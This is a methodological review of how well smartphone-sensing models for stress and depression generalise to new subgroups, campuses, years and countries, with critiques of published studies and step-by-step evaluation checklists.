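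Similar inputs do not guarantee accurate predictions from mental health models either. Adler and colleagues trained models only on the records most similar to each held-out person's. This generally increased the error, except when predicting stress among the patients with schizophrenia. Having fewer training records may explain part of the increase. Adler and colleagues suggest that the link between behaviour and symptoms also varies between people. A classifier given only behavioural data cannot detect this kind of difference, called concept shift.

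A site classifier would be useful to the hospital because it doesn't need stress ratings. Volunteers from the night staff could record two weeks of phone data, and the team could train a classifier to distinguish them from the 60 students. Its AUROC would probably be close to 1 at first, because the two groups are known to differ in places and sleep times. Once the team had removed or corrected those inputs, it could train the classifier again to see what else differs. The team could also use the classifier's output to give more weight to data from students who resemble the staff. It would still need stress ratings from the staff to find out whether the remaining differences matter.

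## Repeating the analysis in a large mixed population and by subgroup

A site classifier can show that two groups behave differently, but not whether phone data still predict stress or mood when behaviour varies more. Researchers can test this by repeating the analysis with the same features, label and training method in a larger, more mixed population, then scoring the results separately for each subgroup. A team with only 60 students can't do this alone, but it can learn what to expect from published studies that have.

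### One app, 57 students and 5,262 other users

Müller and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind. *OAK-Mind*, a November 2026 paper on inferring mental health changes from phone data, still cites it as evidence that such models generalise poorly. Both groups used MindDoc, an Android app that asks about mood up to three times a day for two weeks. Participants counted as depressed if they reported at least two core symptoms of depression (low mood, loss of interest or fatigue) and at least two others, such as poor sleep. The app logged the phone's position whenever it detected a move. The researchers trained the same three algorithms on each group and tested them on people left out of training. The table gives the results for logistic regression, which did best in both groups.

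| Inputs | AUROC, 57 students | AUROC, 5,262 app users across the US |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Step counts | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Demographic data | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| All of these | 0.72 | 0.60 |

Location was the only single input whose score fell sharply. Age, gender and similar facts predicted depression among the app users slightly better than two weeks of location data did.

A model that averages 0.57 could still work well for some groups. Müller and colleagues therefore scored it within 197 subgroups of at least 50 people, defined by gender, age, education, urban or rural home, sexual orientation, ethnicity, or a pair of these. The model did no better in larger subgroups than in smaller ones, and only its scores for rural residents were repeatedly among the lowest.

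They also trained a separate model for each subgroup, in case young city dwellers and older rural people need different rules. These models averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. Chance alone could produce that range, since a model that guesses will score between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of tests on a group of 50 people, half of them depressed. The 0.65 is therefore not clear evidence that the method works for that subgroup. Grouping people by how they moved didn't help either, nor did keeping only those with the most location records.

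### What the comparison leaves open

The score of 0.57 for app users came from a model trained on app users. Nobody tested the students' model on them, so the study doesn't show how far that model's score would fall. Measuring that requires testing a model on new people without changing it.

Both groups were mostly young, so the study also does not compare young people with the general public. Of the students, 72% were aged 18 to 25, as were 61% of the app users (about 3,200 people), and only 11% of the users were over 35. Of the users, 36% had some college education but no degree, and many of them were probably still studying. The groups differed more in race and gender. Two-thirds of the students were of Asian descent and 14% were White, compared with 4% and 77% of the users. Women made up 46% of the students and 69% of the users.

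Timing is another difference. The app users took part between December 2018 and February 2020. The students took part in the spring semester of 2020, when American universities closed their campuses because of COVID-19, but the paper doesn't give their exact dates. If some students took part before the closure and others after it, the closure may have made those sent home both move less and feel worse. A model could then have scored well by detecting the closure.

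Of the 112 students recruited, 18 didn't finish the survey and 37 had fewer than 1,000 location records, which left 51%. Similar rules left 55% of the 9,562 American app users. Because these shares are close, the exclusions probably don't explain the gap between the two groups' scores, but both scores apply only to people whose phones recorded plenty of data.

### Campus, luck or recruitment

Müller and colleagues suggest that the students were easier to predict because they shared an institution, so fewer of the differences in how they moved had causes unrelated to mood. The subgroup models can't rule this out, because even 26-to-35-year-olds in American cities live in many different places and work for different employers. Repeating the study on several campuses, with a separate model for each, would test this explanation.

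With only 57 people and 12 combinations of algorithm and inputs to choose from, the 0.82 could be partly due to luck. The subgroup results are limited evidence against this. If small groups often scored that high by luck, some of the subgroup models should have come closer than 0.65. But the subgroups overlapped, many may have been much larger than 57, and the researchers used only logistic regression on them. A better test would be to draw 1,000 random sets of 57 people from the app users and run all 12 combinations on each. Other researchers could do this now, because Müller and colleagues have published their features and code.

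The way participants were recruited may have lowered the classification score for the app users. They chose to download a mood tracker, while the students joined a study that paid 20 dollars. If most people who track their mood feel low, even app users classified as not depressed may be close to the cut-off, which makes the two classes harder to separate.

The most likely explanation seems to be a real campus effect combined with some luck, though the study can't show how much each contributed. Either one implies that 0.82 will not hold in a mixed workforce. Only under the recruitment explanation could the result be much better than 0.57 among people who don't track their mood, and a second large study makes that less likely.

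### When more movement goes with more depression

*Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools* (Adler, Stamatis and colleagues, 2024) studied 650 people across the United States. It is separate from the 2022 study, also led by Adler, that pooled students with patients. The researchers recruited participants through social media, online advertisements and a research panel, and deliberately enrolled extra people with depressive symptoms. For 16 weeks, participants' Android phones recorded location and screen unlocks, from which the researchers also estimated sleep. Every three weeks, participants answered the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. This gave six records per person, and 46% of the records had a score of 10 or more.

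The best model, tested on people left out of training, reached an AUROC of 0.55. The published interval of 0.54 to 0.57 reflects only random variation from splitting the data. An interval that also included variation from recruitment would run from about 0.51 to 0.59. *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, a summary by the National Institute of Mental Health, which funded the study, calls the model "only moderately accurate", a generous description of a score so close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

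Adler and colleagues then looked for the people whom the model ranked wrongly. An AUROC within each group isn't enough for this, as four invented risk scores show:

| | Depressed | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Younger person | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Older person | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The ranking is perfect within each age group. But the healthy younger person scores higher than the depressed older one, so a clinic working down a single list would call the healthy person before the depressed one. The AUROC over all four pairs of a depressed and a healthy person is 0.75.

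Adler and colleagues therefore calculated three AUROCs for each group. The first compares depressed and healthy people within the group, the second compares the group's depressed members with healthy people from other groups, and the third compares its healthy members with depressed people from other groups. For people with family incomes under $20,000, the three figures were 0.46, 0.60 and 0.42, because the model tended to give them high scores whether or not they were depressed. Healthy unemployed people fared worst, ranking below depressed people from other groups in only 38% of pairs. The model tended to give people with jobs low scores, and ranked those who were depressed above healthy people from other groups in only 43% of pairs.

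The differences in scores were small. After adjusting for other attributes, healthy unemployed people scored only about 0.03 higher than healthy employed people on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's scores must have been so close together that this shift changed their order.

According to the researchers, a likely cause is that behaviour relates to depression differently across groups. Overall, the model associated more movement with lower risk, in line with earlier research, but in several groups more movement was associated with higher risk. The table shows the change in the log-odds of depression for a one-standard-deviation increase in each measure.

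| Measure | Group with a negative relation | Group with a positive relation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of location records made while travelling | Insured: −0.15 | Uninsured: +0.32 |
| Regularity of daily movement | Employed: −0.16 | On disability: +0.44 |
| How evenly people spread their time over places | Family income of $60,000 to $99,999: −0.34 | Family income under $20,000: +0.35 |
| Phone use from 6 am to noon | Aged 18 to 25: −0.77 | Aged 65 to 74: +0.60 |

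The first row shows how concept shift damages a model. Among insured people, an increase of one standard deviation in travelling went with 14% lower odds of depression, but among uninsured people it went with 38% higher odds. A model trained on travel data without insurance status has to apply one slope to everyone. The study had 603 insured and 43 uninsured participants, so the average of the two log-odds slopes, weighted by group size, is about −0.12. A model with that slope gives uninsured people who travel a lot a lower depression score than those who stay at home, when their odds of depression are actually higher. Recruiting thousands more insured people would not correct this, because it would move the average closer to the insured group's slope.

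Adler and colleagues offer two reasons why movement could mean different things for different groups. People on low incomes or disability benefits may travel to deal with bureaucracy, which is stressful. The data also date from 2019 to 2021, when going out often meant that someone had an essential job and a higher risk of catching COVID-19. Differences in how groups answer the PHQ-8 are a less likely explanation, since earlier work found that it functions similarly across demographic and socioeconomic groups.

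The reversals are less certain than the published intervals suggest. The interval for insured people is ±0.07, about what 3,600 independent records would give, but those records came from 603 people. Counting each person only once widens the interval for the 43 uninsured people from about ±0.2 to about ±0.6, so that it includes zero. The right width is somewhere in between. The three reversals for movement point in the same direction but are not independent, because many people on low incomes are also uninsured or on disability benefits. The reversal for phone use is based on only 22 people aged 65 to 74. Concept shift is a good explanation for the low AUROC, but the study doesn't establish how large the shift is in any one group.

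Müller and colleagues gave demographic data to tree-based models, which can learn a different rule for each group, but the models did no better than logistic regression. Adler and colleagues personalised their model instead, which raised the AUROC to 0.68. However, simply using each person's first PHQ-8 result as the prediction scored above 0.80.

### What 19 other studies found about movement

The low scores in both large studies fit the wider evidence on location and depression. Terhorst, Knauer and colleagues (2024), in *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms*, combined 19 studies with 2,930 people. Eight of the studies targeted students and young adults, and the median sample was 72. The prediction intervals give the range in which a new study's correlation would probably fall. The last column converts each pooled correlation into the AUROC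 of that measure used alone, assuming that both the measure and depression follow a bell curve and that the classes are split at the average.

| Measure | Pooled correlation with depression | Prediction interval | AUROC alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled | −0.25 | −0.30 to −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Variance of location | −0.17 | −0.36 to 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Evenness of time over places | −0.13 | −0.35 to 0.10 | 0.56 |
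| Number of places | −0.11 | −0.25 to 0.04 | 0.55 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | −0.09 to 0.27 | 0.55 |

An AUROC of 0.82 requires a correlation of about 0.68 under the same assumptions. Several measures together can predict better than one alone, but these overlap heavily because someone who stays at home also covers less distance and visits fewer places. Except for distance, every measure in the table could plausibly show no correlation, or one in the opposite direction, in the next study.

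In *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016) used the StudentLife data from 48 students and found correlations of −0.43 to −0.46 for several location measures, including variance and evenness. These correlations are more than twice as strong as the pooled ones, although the pooled ones include them.

Even the pooled figures may be too high. Fifteen of the 19 studies were too small to detect a correlation of 0.20 reliably, and Terhorst and colleagues found signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Their review includes only studies with a correlation to report and leaves out Müller and colleagues' app users, who outnumber all the review's participants combined. The figure for distance may not be inflated, since small studies found weaker correlations for it than large ones did.

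Terhorst and colleagues still conclude that location data may benefit diagnosis. A correlation of −0.25 could add something to other information, but an AUROC of 0.61 is too low to pick out individuals.

These correlations compare different people, so they show whether people who stay at home more tend to be more depressed. An app that monitors people over time depends instead on whether one person becomes more depressed in weeks spent at home. Only three of the studies measured this, and their methods differed too much to pool the results. The largest of the three, with 290 people in the Netherlands, Spain and the UK, found stronger correlations within people than between them, which is a reason to study monitoring separately from screening.

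A person's circumstances can be more strongly related to how long they spend at home than their symptoms are. In *The Association Between Home Stay and Symptom Severity in Major Depressive Disorder*, Laiou, Kaliukhovich and colleagues (2022) studied 164 patients in the UK, Spain and the Netherlands. The median patient without a job spent 22.6 hours a day at home, compared with 19.7 hours for those in work, a category that included students and carers. An increase of one standard deviation in symptoms went with only 0.10 standard deviations more time at home, while an increase of one standard deviation in age went with 0.24 more. Laiou and colleagues call the link with symptoms significant, but their interval reflects only which two weeks they drew for each patient. An ordinary interval for 164 people would be about 0.10 ± 0.15, which includes zero.

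### Larger and newer studies

More data and better features may raise these scores. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model called SensorFM on unlabelled data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. They then used its output to predict 35 health and personal measures in other people, including PHQ-8 scores for 4,241 of them. SensorFM did better than hand-made features on 34 of the 35 tasks, and better than age, sex, body mass index and race on 24 of the 30 tasks where they made that comparison. These results are good evidence that researchers have been using wearable data inefficiently, but they don't show that the model works equally well for everyone. The mental health study tried to recruit under-represented groups, but across the three studies that supplied the labels, 79% of participants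 were White, and all participants already used a Fitbit or similar device or had agreed to wear one. Narayanswamy and colleagues call for validation in specific subgroups.

Momentary feelings remain hard to predict in new people. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained models on iPhone and Apple Watch data from 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. Across 15 questions, such as whether someone felt sad or stressed at that moment, the best AUROCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.59. Even these scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the best of ten sets of inputs for each question by its score on the test group.

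Akre-Bhide and colleagues' models did better for men on seven of the nine questions about feelings, although only about 16 of the 50 participants were men. A few unusual men could account for the difference, and the intervals don't fully reflect this possibility because the researchers calculated them by resampling answers, not people. For some groups the ranking was inverted, as in Adler and colleagues' study.

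Two other studies from 2026 found small gains from sensor data. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* reports that, in a mostly healthy sample, phone data improved only modestly on predictions from people's initial symptoms. *Individual-Level Modeling of Depressive Symptom Severity Using Smartphone and Wearable Data* reports that sensor data improved on a simple personal baseline for only some of the people followed over a year. Its conclusion that no single sensing profile suits everyone is consistent with the reversals between groups, although it concerns differences between individuals.

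### How to check subgroups

An evaluator can run the following check on any model that has predictions and labels for people left out of training.

1. **Choose the groups before seeing any results.** Start from the comparison of the cohort with the target population and pick groups whose behaviour could mean something different. For the hospital's night staff, these might be parents of young children, people with a second job, and porters, who walk all night whatever their mood. Keep the list short. With 20 groups and no real differences, one 95% interval will miss the true value on average.
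2. Count the people and the positive cases in each group, and work out how wide the interval will be. Drop or combine groups that are too small at this stage, so that the results can't influence the choice.
3. Calculate the three AUROCs for each group, using the same model and the same scores throughout. The AUROC within the group shows whether the model can rank its members. The two across groups show whether its members will be called too often or too seldom from a shared list.
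4. Check calibration in each group by comparing the average predicted risk with the share of people who were actually stressed or depressed, and count how many healthy people the alarm threshold flags.
5. **Calculate intervals by resampling people.** Draw people at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, keep all the records of each person drawn, and recalculate the scores. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Do the same for the difference between two groups, since one group can be clearly above 0.5 and another not even when the gap between them is due to chance.
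6. If a group's AUROC is low, compare the relation between each input and the label inside and outside the group. A reversed sign suggests concept shift. A weak relation in the same direction may only mean that people in the group are much alike.

Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*, show why the fifth step matters. Their best model classified mental health correctly for 87% of 34 men and 71% of 21 women. They describe this 16-percentage-point gap as highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test, like Müller and colleagues', counts reshuffles of the same people as separate observations. Counting each person once gives a margin of about ±22 points, so the model could be somewhat more accurate for women. Park and colleagues then altered the inputs to shrink the gap, which fell to under 2 points. With so few people,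 nobody can tell whether this corrected a bias or fitted the model to noise.

### When a group is too small to report

Müller and colleagues required at least 50 people in a subgroup, while Adler and colleagues required at least 15. The table shows the approximate 95% margin around an AUROC of 0.70 when each person counts once.

| People in the group | Half are positive cases | One in five is a positive case |
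|---|---|---|
| 15 | ±0.28 | ±0.37 |
| 50 | ±0.15 | ±0.20 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.14 |
| 200 | ±0.07 | ±0.10 |
| 400 | ±0.05 | ±0.07 |

A reasonable rule is to report no AUROC for a group if the confidence interval around the developers' hoped-for score would include 0.5. For a hoped-for score of 0.70, this rules out groups of 15 in either column. A group of 50 with ten positive cases is just about large enough to show that the model does better than guessing. Showing that it works less well for one group than for another takes far more people. An observed gap of 0.10 between two groups of equal size needs about 200 people in each to reach borderline statistical significance if half are positive cases, or 400 if one in five is.

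For a subgroup below the minimum size, the report should give the number of people and positive cases and state that they are too few for a score. Phanord and colleagues similarly explained that their sample of 24 students was too small to model men and women separately. Publishing an AUROC of 0.45 or 0.80 for such a group would be worse than leaving it out, because readers remember the score without its margin of error.

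When a group is too small for the evaluator to report a score, the report should not imply that the model works for that group. Suppose the hospital tests the model on 300 night staff, including 24 porters, five of whom are highly stressed. The evaluator can report a score for the staff as a whole, but for the porters can say only that the test included 24 of them and could not show whether the model works for them. The hospital then has to collect data from more porters, perhaps at other hospitals, or leave porters out of any claim that the model works.

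## Testing on another campus, in another year and in another country

Subgroup scores still come from people who joined the same study as the training participants. The next check uses people from a campus, year or country not in the training data. Researchers with data from several sites can run a leave-one-site-out test, in which they train a model on all the sites but one, test it on the site they left out, and repeat this for every site.

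### Running a leave-one-site-out test

1. **Define a site by what will change in use.** For a model that will go to new universities, all the years of data from one university count as one site. For a model that will assess next year's students at the same university, each year is a site.
2. Keep only the features that every site recorded, and calculate them in the same way everywhere. Do the same for the label.
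3. Look for people who took part at more than one site, and leave them out of training whenever they are in the test set.
4. **Freeze the choices in the table below** before opening the data from the held-out site.
5. Train on the remaining sites, and tune the model on those sites alone. Leaving out one training site at a time during tuning favours settings that work somewhere new.
6. Open the held-out data once, and calculate the score and its interval by resampling people.
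7. Start again with the next site, and report each site's score as well as the average.

| Choice to freeze | How to fix it in advance |
|---|---|
| Label | Use a published cut-off, or calculate one from the training sites |
| Scaling and gap-filling | Take the averages and spreads from the training sites |
| Algorithm | Name the candidates, the settings to try and the rule for choosing between them |
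| End of training | Decide when to stop from the training sites' data |
| Alarm threshold | Set it on the training sites |
| Success | Name the score, the baselines and the smallest improvement that would count |

A single choice left open until testing can matter more than the method. *GLOBEM*, a 2022 study of depression models by Xu, Liu and colleagues, measured the effect of choosing when to stop training. Neural networks pass through the training data many times and eventually start to memorise it. When the researchers stopped each network at the pass that scored best on the held-out dataset, the AUROC of one method rose from 0.511 to 0.582. They reported this as a theoretical upper limit, because nobody could choose the stopping point that way in real use.

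In *EmoPhone*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) set out clear rules for this kind of test. They studied stress and mood in students at one Korean university in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and held out each year in turn. They used only features available in all three years, took the cut-off between high and low stress from the training data, and gave every algorithm 30 rounds of tuning. They did not use labels from the held-out year for training, tuning or choosing settings. They acknowledge that their main test doesn't fully separate people, because 14 students took part in more than one year.

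A leave-one-site-out test evaluates the training procedure, because it trains a new model for each held-out site. The model that a team finally releases, usually trained on all the sites together, still needs external validation. The choice of sites also limits the conclusion. Good results at three universities are a reason to expect good results at a fourth, but they are weak evidence about the hospital, because none of the three has night shifts.

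### Four datasets from two universities

The *GLOBEM* team, which included StudentLife's leader, Andrew Campbell, pooled data from two US universities, collected over ten weeks in the spring of 2018 and of 2019. The first university supplied datasets of 155 and 218 students, and the second 93 and 152. The team counted 534 different students, 81 of whom took part in both years. The models used four weeks of data on location, phone use, activity and sleep to predict whether a student had at least mild depressive symptoms in a given week, which usually meant a PHQ-4 score above 2.

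Xu and colleagues first rebuilt nine published algorithms, retrained them on each dataset and tested them on students left out of training. Four of the algorithms had published scores of 0.62 to 0.81 for weekly or similarly frequent predictions, but their average balanced accuracy on the new datasets was between 0.50 and 0.52. The size of the drop is approximate because the published scores use different measures, but it occurred despite the retraining. Missing sensors were part of the reason. For two other algorithms, first developed on some of the same data, leaving out Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, call, message and battery data lowered scores by about 7 percentage points. Xu and colleagues also suspect that some of the published features suited their original cohorts too closely.

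The best of the nine came from a 2021 paper by Chikersal and colleagues. Its balanced accuracy within datasets was 58.8% according to the text, although the four results in the paper's table average 59.3%. When the researchers trained it on three datasets and tested it on the fourth, its balanced accuracy fell to 52.0%, even though each model was trained on at least 400 student records (counting each student once a year), compared with at most about 207 within a single dataset.

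The fair comparison is between 58.8% and 52.0%, but a summary table in the paper makes the drop look much larger. The table is headed as AUROCs for weekly depression and gives this algorithm 0.749 on a single dataset and 0.541 on a held-out one. The 0.749 is actually its balanced accuracy at predicting depression at the end of term, a task on which it did much better.

A new method called Reorder did best on held-out datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.575 and a balanced accuracy of 55.2%. Its AUROCs on the four datasets were 0.584, 0.588, 0.580 and 0.548. If the four datasets were a random sample of all such datasets, its AUROC on a fifth would probably fall between about 0.51 and 0.64. For the Chikersal algorithm, whose scores varied more, the range is about 0.42 to 0.66. Both ranges are too narrow for a new university, because the four datasets came from only two universities. Xu and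 colleagues call an AUROC of 0.575 "still far from being deployable".

### Campus, year or person

In these tests, the training data always included another dataset from the same university as the held-out one. To find out what makes a new dataset difficult, Xu and colleagues ran three further tests. They trained on one university and tested on the other, trained on one year and tested on the other, and trained on returning students in one year and tested on the same students in another. The last column averages the published results of all 26 models, so that the comparison does not depend on whichever model happened to score best.

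| Test | What changes | Best AUROC | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset left out | Most of the students, and either the campus or the year | 0.575 | 0.512 |
| Other university | Campus, all the students, phone app, some sensors | 0.531 | 0.506 |
| Other year | Year, most of the students | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Same students, other year | Year | 0.616 | 0.536 |

Reorder's score fell from 0.575 with one dataset left out to 0.524 at the other university. A team planning to offer a model to new campuses should use the lower figure. Part of the drop may come from training on only one university.

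The researchers conclude that a new campus is harder than a new year, but the evidence is thin. Counting each student once a year gives a margin of about ±0.05 around an AUROC of 0.53, so 0.531 and 0.542 are practically the same. The averages are also almost equal. The clearest difference is between new students and familiar ones, which supports their main conclusion that differences between individuals cause most of the difficulty.

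However, the score of 0.616 has two possible explanations. The link between behaviour and depression may be stable within each person but differ between people. Or the model may recognise returning students and repeat last year's label, which would work for anyone whose symptoms had not changed much. A baseline that gives each student their own most common label from last year would help distinguish these explanations. With only 81 returning students, the margin of error around 0.616 could also be as wide as ±0.13.

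The universities also used different instruments, which complicates the comparison. The first measured activity and sleep with Fitbits, while the second estimated them from phone sensors. A simple classifier trained on data from only 50 students identified which dataset a record came from 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The figure fell to 68% after the researchers rescaled every feature by each student's own median and range, but an app can't do that on a new user's first day.

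The other complication is that students in the first dataset never answered the PHQ-4. Xu and colleagues therefore derived a rule from the second dataset, where students had answered both questionnaires. The rule labelled students as depressed if they rated their distress above 1 or their nervousness above 2 on five-point scales. In cross-validation, it matched the PHQ-4 label 74.5% of the time. If the errors were random and equally common in both classes, a model with a true AUROC of 0.60 would appear to score only about 0.55. But label errors can't explain the low averages, because the Chikersal algorithm had its best result on the first dataset (0.590) and Reorder had its second best.

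### Why methods built for new datasets gained little

Computer scientists have developed methods for training models that will work on data from an unfamiliar source, mostly for images and text. They call the sources domains and the aim domain generalisation. The model sees no data at all from the new source during training. Xu and colleagues tried several approaches, treating either each dataset or each student as a domain:

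- **Blending examples.** Mixup creates artificial training records by averaging pairs of real ones, labels included, so that the model learns smoother rules.
- **Hiding the source.** A domain-adversarial network trains two parts against each other. One tries to work out which dataset a record came from, while the other tries to describe the record in a way that makes this impossible.
- Invariant risk minimisation looks for relations between behaviour and label that hold equally well in every training dataset.
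- **Separating the common from the specific.** The network learns one set of weights for what the domains share and another for what is peculiar to each.
- **Rehearsal.** Meta-learning repeatedly sets aside some of the training domains as if they were new, and rewards changes to the model that also help there.

None of these methods achieved an average AUROC above 0.523 on held-out datasets. Ordinary training, which does nothing special to handle new sources, also reached 0.523 with one type of network. Hiding the source of the data gave 0.496 when each dataset counted as a source and 0.500 when each student did.

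Reorder did better by giving the network a second task. It cuts four weeks of behaviour data into ten pieces, shuffles them, and trains the network to identify which of 200 preset orders the pieces are in while also predicting depression. The second task needs no labels, and solving it requires the network to learn how one day usually follows from another. The same type of network without this task scored 0.516, which was 0.059 lower than Reorder.

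The other methods probably gained so little for several reasons. Three training datasets from two campuses show little of how campuses differ, so a relation can hold in all three by chance. Treating each student as a domain gives hundreds of domains, but only about 13 labels in each. Some methods may also remove useful information. The share of weekly reports with depressive symptoms ranged from 36% to 50% across the datasets, so a network that hides which dataset a record came from may also hide some of the difference between depressed and healthy students.

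Concept shift is a more basic obstacle. If long evenings at the library go with low mood on one campus and good mood on another, making the two campuses' data look alike won't produce a rule that works on both. A method also can't carry over a signal that doesn't exist, and even within a dataset, the best balanced accuracy on new students was just 0.59.

Later results from Korea are similar. Zhang and colleagues found that domain-generalisation methods improved on an ordinary neural network by at most 0.007 when tested on a held-out year, and did not beat decision trees with ordinary training. Within a single year, the best of these methods improved on the ordinary network by 0.018 for new students.

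### Four years at one university, before and after COVID-19

The first university continued its study, which removed some of the complications. In *GLOBEM Dataset*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues released data from every spring from 2018 to 2021, covering 497 students, many of whom took part more than once. The study used Fitbits and an app built on the same software in all four years, so the data show what happens when the year and the students change but the campus and the sensors stay much the same.

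The third year of data collection began just after the national lockdown. In the last two years, students took nearly half as many steps a day as in the first two, visited fewer places and spent more time on their phones. By 2021, travel distances had almost returned to their earlier level, but step counts were still much lower.

GLOBEM's *Benchmark* page lists results for 25 models, apparently as balanced accuracies. For the pandemic test, the team trained the models on data from the two years before COVID-19 and tested them on data from the two years after it began, then did the reverse. The last column again shows averages calculated from the published results.

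| Test | Best model | Average of 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| Same students, last fifth of their data | 0.691 | 0.560 |
| One year left out | 0.547 | 0.513 |
| Across the start of the pandemic | 0.528 | 0.511 |
| Returning students in another year | 0.573 | 0.520 |

The average score was almost the same across the start of the pandemic as with one year left out. This is little evidence that the models withstood the pandemic, because the average model scored only 0.513 on a new year and had little room to fall. The pandemic may have affected the best models slightly more, since Reorder fell from 0.547 to 0.525, although it had two years of training data for this test instead of three.

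The model that scored highest on the last fifth of each student's data, at 0.691, searches for combinations of habits that separate depressed students from healthy ones. When tested on a year left out of training, it scored 0.502, lower than most of the other models. The 0.691 may also be less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark has no baseline that predicts each student's most common earlier answer.

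### Students in eight countries

*Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) reports on the same phone study run in eight countries between September and November 2020. The 678 participants came from one university per country, with 240 in Italy, 214 in Mongolia, 72 in the UK, 41 in China, 39 in India, 28 in Paraguay, 24 in Denmark and 20 in Mexico. Every 30 to 60 minutes, an Android app asked them about their mood, what they were doing, where they were and who they were with, which produced about 330,000 complete reports.

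The models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They classified each mood report as negative or not, using 105 features from the ten minutes around it. Half of that window came after the prompt, so answering the questions may have produced some of the touches and screen time.

They tested both population-level and partly personalised models. For the partly personalised ones, they moved a random half of each test student's reports into the training set and removed the same number of other reports. Splitting at random puts reports from the same afternoon in both the training and test sets, which raises the score, as in any mixed split.

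| Training data | AUROC, population-level | AUROC, partly personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Same country | 0.51 on average, from 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.85 on average, from 0.78 to 0.98 |
| One other country | 0.46 to 0.55, depending on the training country | 0.66 to 0.73, depending on the training country |
| The seven other countries | 0.51 on average, from 0.41 to 0.56 | – |
| All eight countries | 0.52 | 0.83 |

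The 0.55 for the model trained in China appears to be a misprint, since that model's seven results in other countries average 0.50. With that corrected, the top of the range is 0.52, and the average over all 56 pairs of countries is 0.49.

Meegahapola and colleagues conclude that the models do not generalise well to other countries. The population-level results support a stronger conclusion, that the models also failed on new students from the country where they were trained. A model trained on Italian students scored 0.55 on other Italian students, and the average for all eight countries was 0.51. These scores are close to guessing, so testing in another country could not make them noticeably worse. Anyone who reads only that a model scored 0.49 abroad might blame culture or language for a failure that also occurred at home.

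Training on data from more countries didn't help. Models trained on seven countries and tested on the eighth averaged 0.51, the same as models trained within one country. The researchers suggest that the pandemic may have weakened the signal by keeping students indoors, where location and movement vary less.

The partly personalised models did get worse, falling from 0.85 to about 0.69. Other students' data from the same country may have helped, even though they were no use on their own. But the test students' share of the training data may also have changed. Within a country, their own reports made up about one-eighth of the training set, whereas even half of all the Danish reports would make up only about 3% of a training set the size of Italy's. When the researchers trained on all eight countries together, which kept the share at about one-eighth, the score was 0.83, so adding foreign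 data did little harm in itself. Training a model only on each student's own half of the reports would show how much other people's data contributed.

### Whether nearby countries are easier

The researchers also propose that models transfer better between similar countries. The partly personalised model trained in Italy scored 0.78 in the UK and 0.76 in Denmark, but no more than 0.70 elsewhere. A single model covering the three European countries scored 0.89, compared with 0.83 for one covering all eight countries and 0.79 for one covering China, India and Mongolia. Meegahapola and colleagues suggest that European students have more similar daily routines, but add that several of the samples are too small for strong claims.

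There are reasons to expect place to have some effect. In the UK, students were alone for 87% of their negative reports and 68% of their positive ones, but in China and Denmark they were more often alone when in a good mood than in a bad one. Cycling was associated with positive moods in Denmark but was not among the leading signs of good mood in any other country. These differences could be examples of concept shift, although the Danish data come from 24 people.

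The population-level results are a cleaner test because they contain no data from the students being assessed. If European routines were alike enough to matter, a model from one European country should rank moods in another better than a model from elsewhere. The six European pairs averaged 0.475, slightly below the 0.494 for the other 50 pairs. In a second task, which separated positive, neutral and negative moods, the European pairs did better, at 0.535 compared with 0.497. The two tasks gave opposite results for the same students, so the evidence is weak.

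Sample size explains the pattern better than geography does. When the researchers tested models from the other seven countries on Italy's 240 students, every two-class score was between 0.49 and 0.51. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.53 on Mongolia's 214 students and from 0.32 to 0.58 on Mexico's 20. Random guessing would produce the same pattern, with scores close to 0.5 in large groups and widely scattered in small ones. Three of the highest scores, all 0.58, were for models from Denmark tested in Mexico and Paraguay and a model from Mexico tested in Denmark. These countries had the three smallest samples and have little else in common.

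The study also can't separate differences between countries from differences between campuses, because it included only one university per country. The British participants all attended the London School of Economics, which Meegahapola and colleagues describe as having many international students. Testing whether two Italian campuses are more alike than an Italian and a Danish one would require several universities in each country, with enough students at each.

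### Results from 2026

Newer models have improved on some of these scores, but their evaluations use different data splits and measures, so a higher score doesn't always mean better performance on new people.

The closest successor to the original GLOBEM test is in *TimeSRL* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model to describe two weeks of behaviour in words and then predict a questionnaire score from the description. Fan and colleagues trained the model on two years of the public GLOBEM data and tested it on a third, rotating the years. Its predictions of anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 6, were wrong by 1.24 points on average, compared with 1.29 for Reorder and 1.28 for the best earlier method. They also report significantly lower errors for depression.

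An improvement of 0.04 points is too small to matter to a counsellor. The comparison also lacks a baseline that predicts the same score for everyone, which can have a low average error when most students report few symptoms. Fan and colleagues say the three years have no students in common. That can only be true if they removed returning students, because those years contain 550 student records and the four-year dataset has only 497 students.

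They also trained the model on GLOBEM and tested it on the College Experience Study, and then did the reverse. This changes the campus, app and sensors, so it is a much better test for a developer planning to use a model at a new university. The model had lower errors than the baselines on every task and did almost as well as when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. It may have learned something general about behaviour and mood, or it may have found little signal in the first place, since the eight-country study shows that such a model also loses little when it moves. Comparing the model with a constant prediction would help to distinguish these explanations here too.

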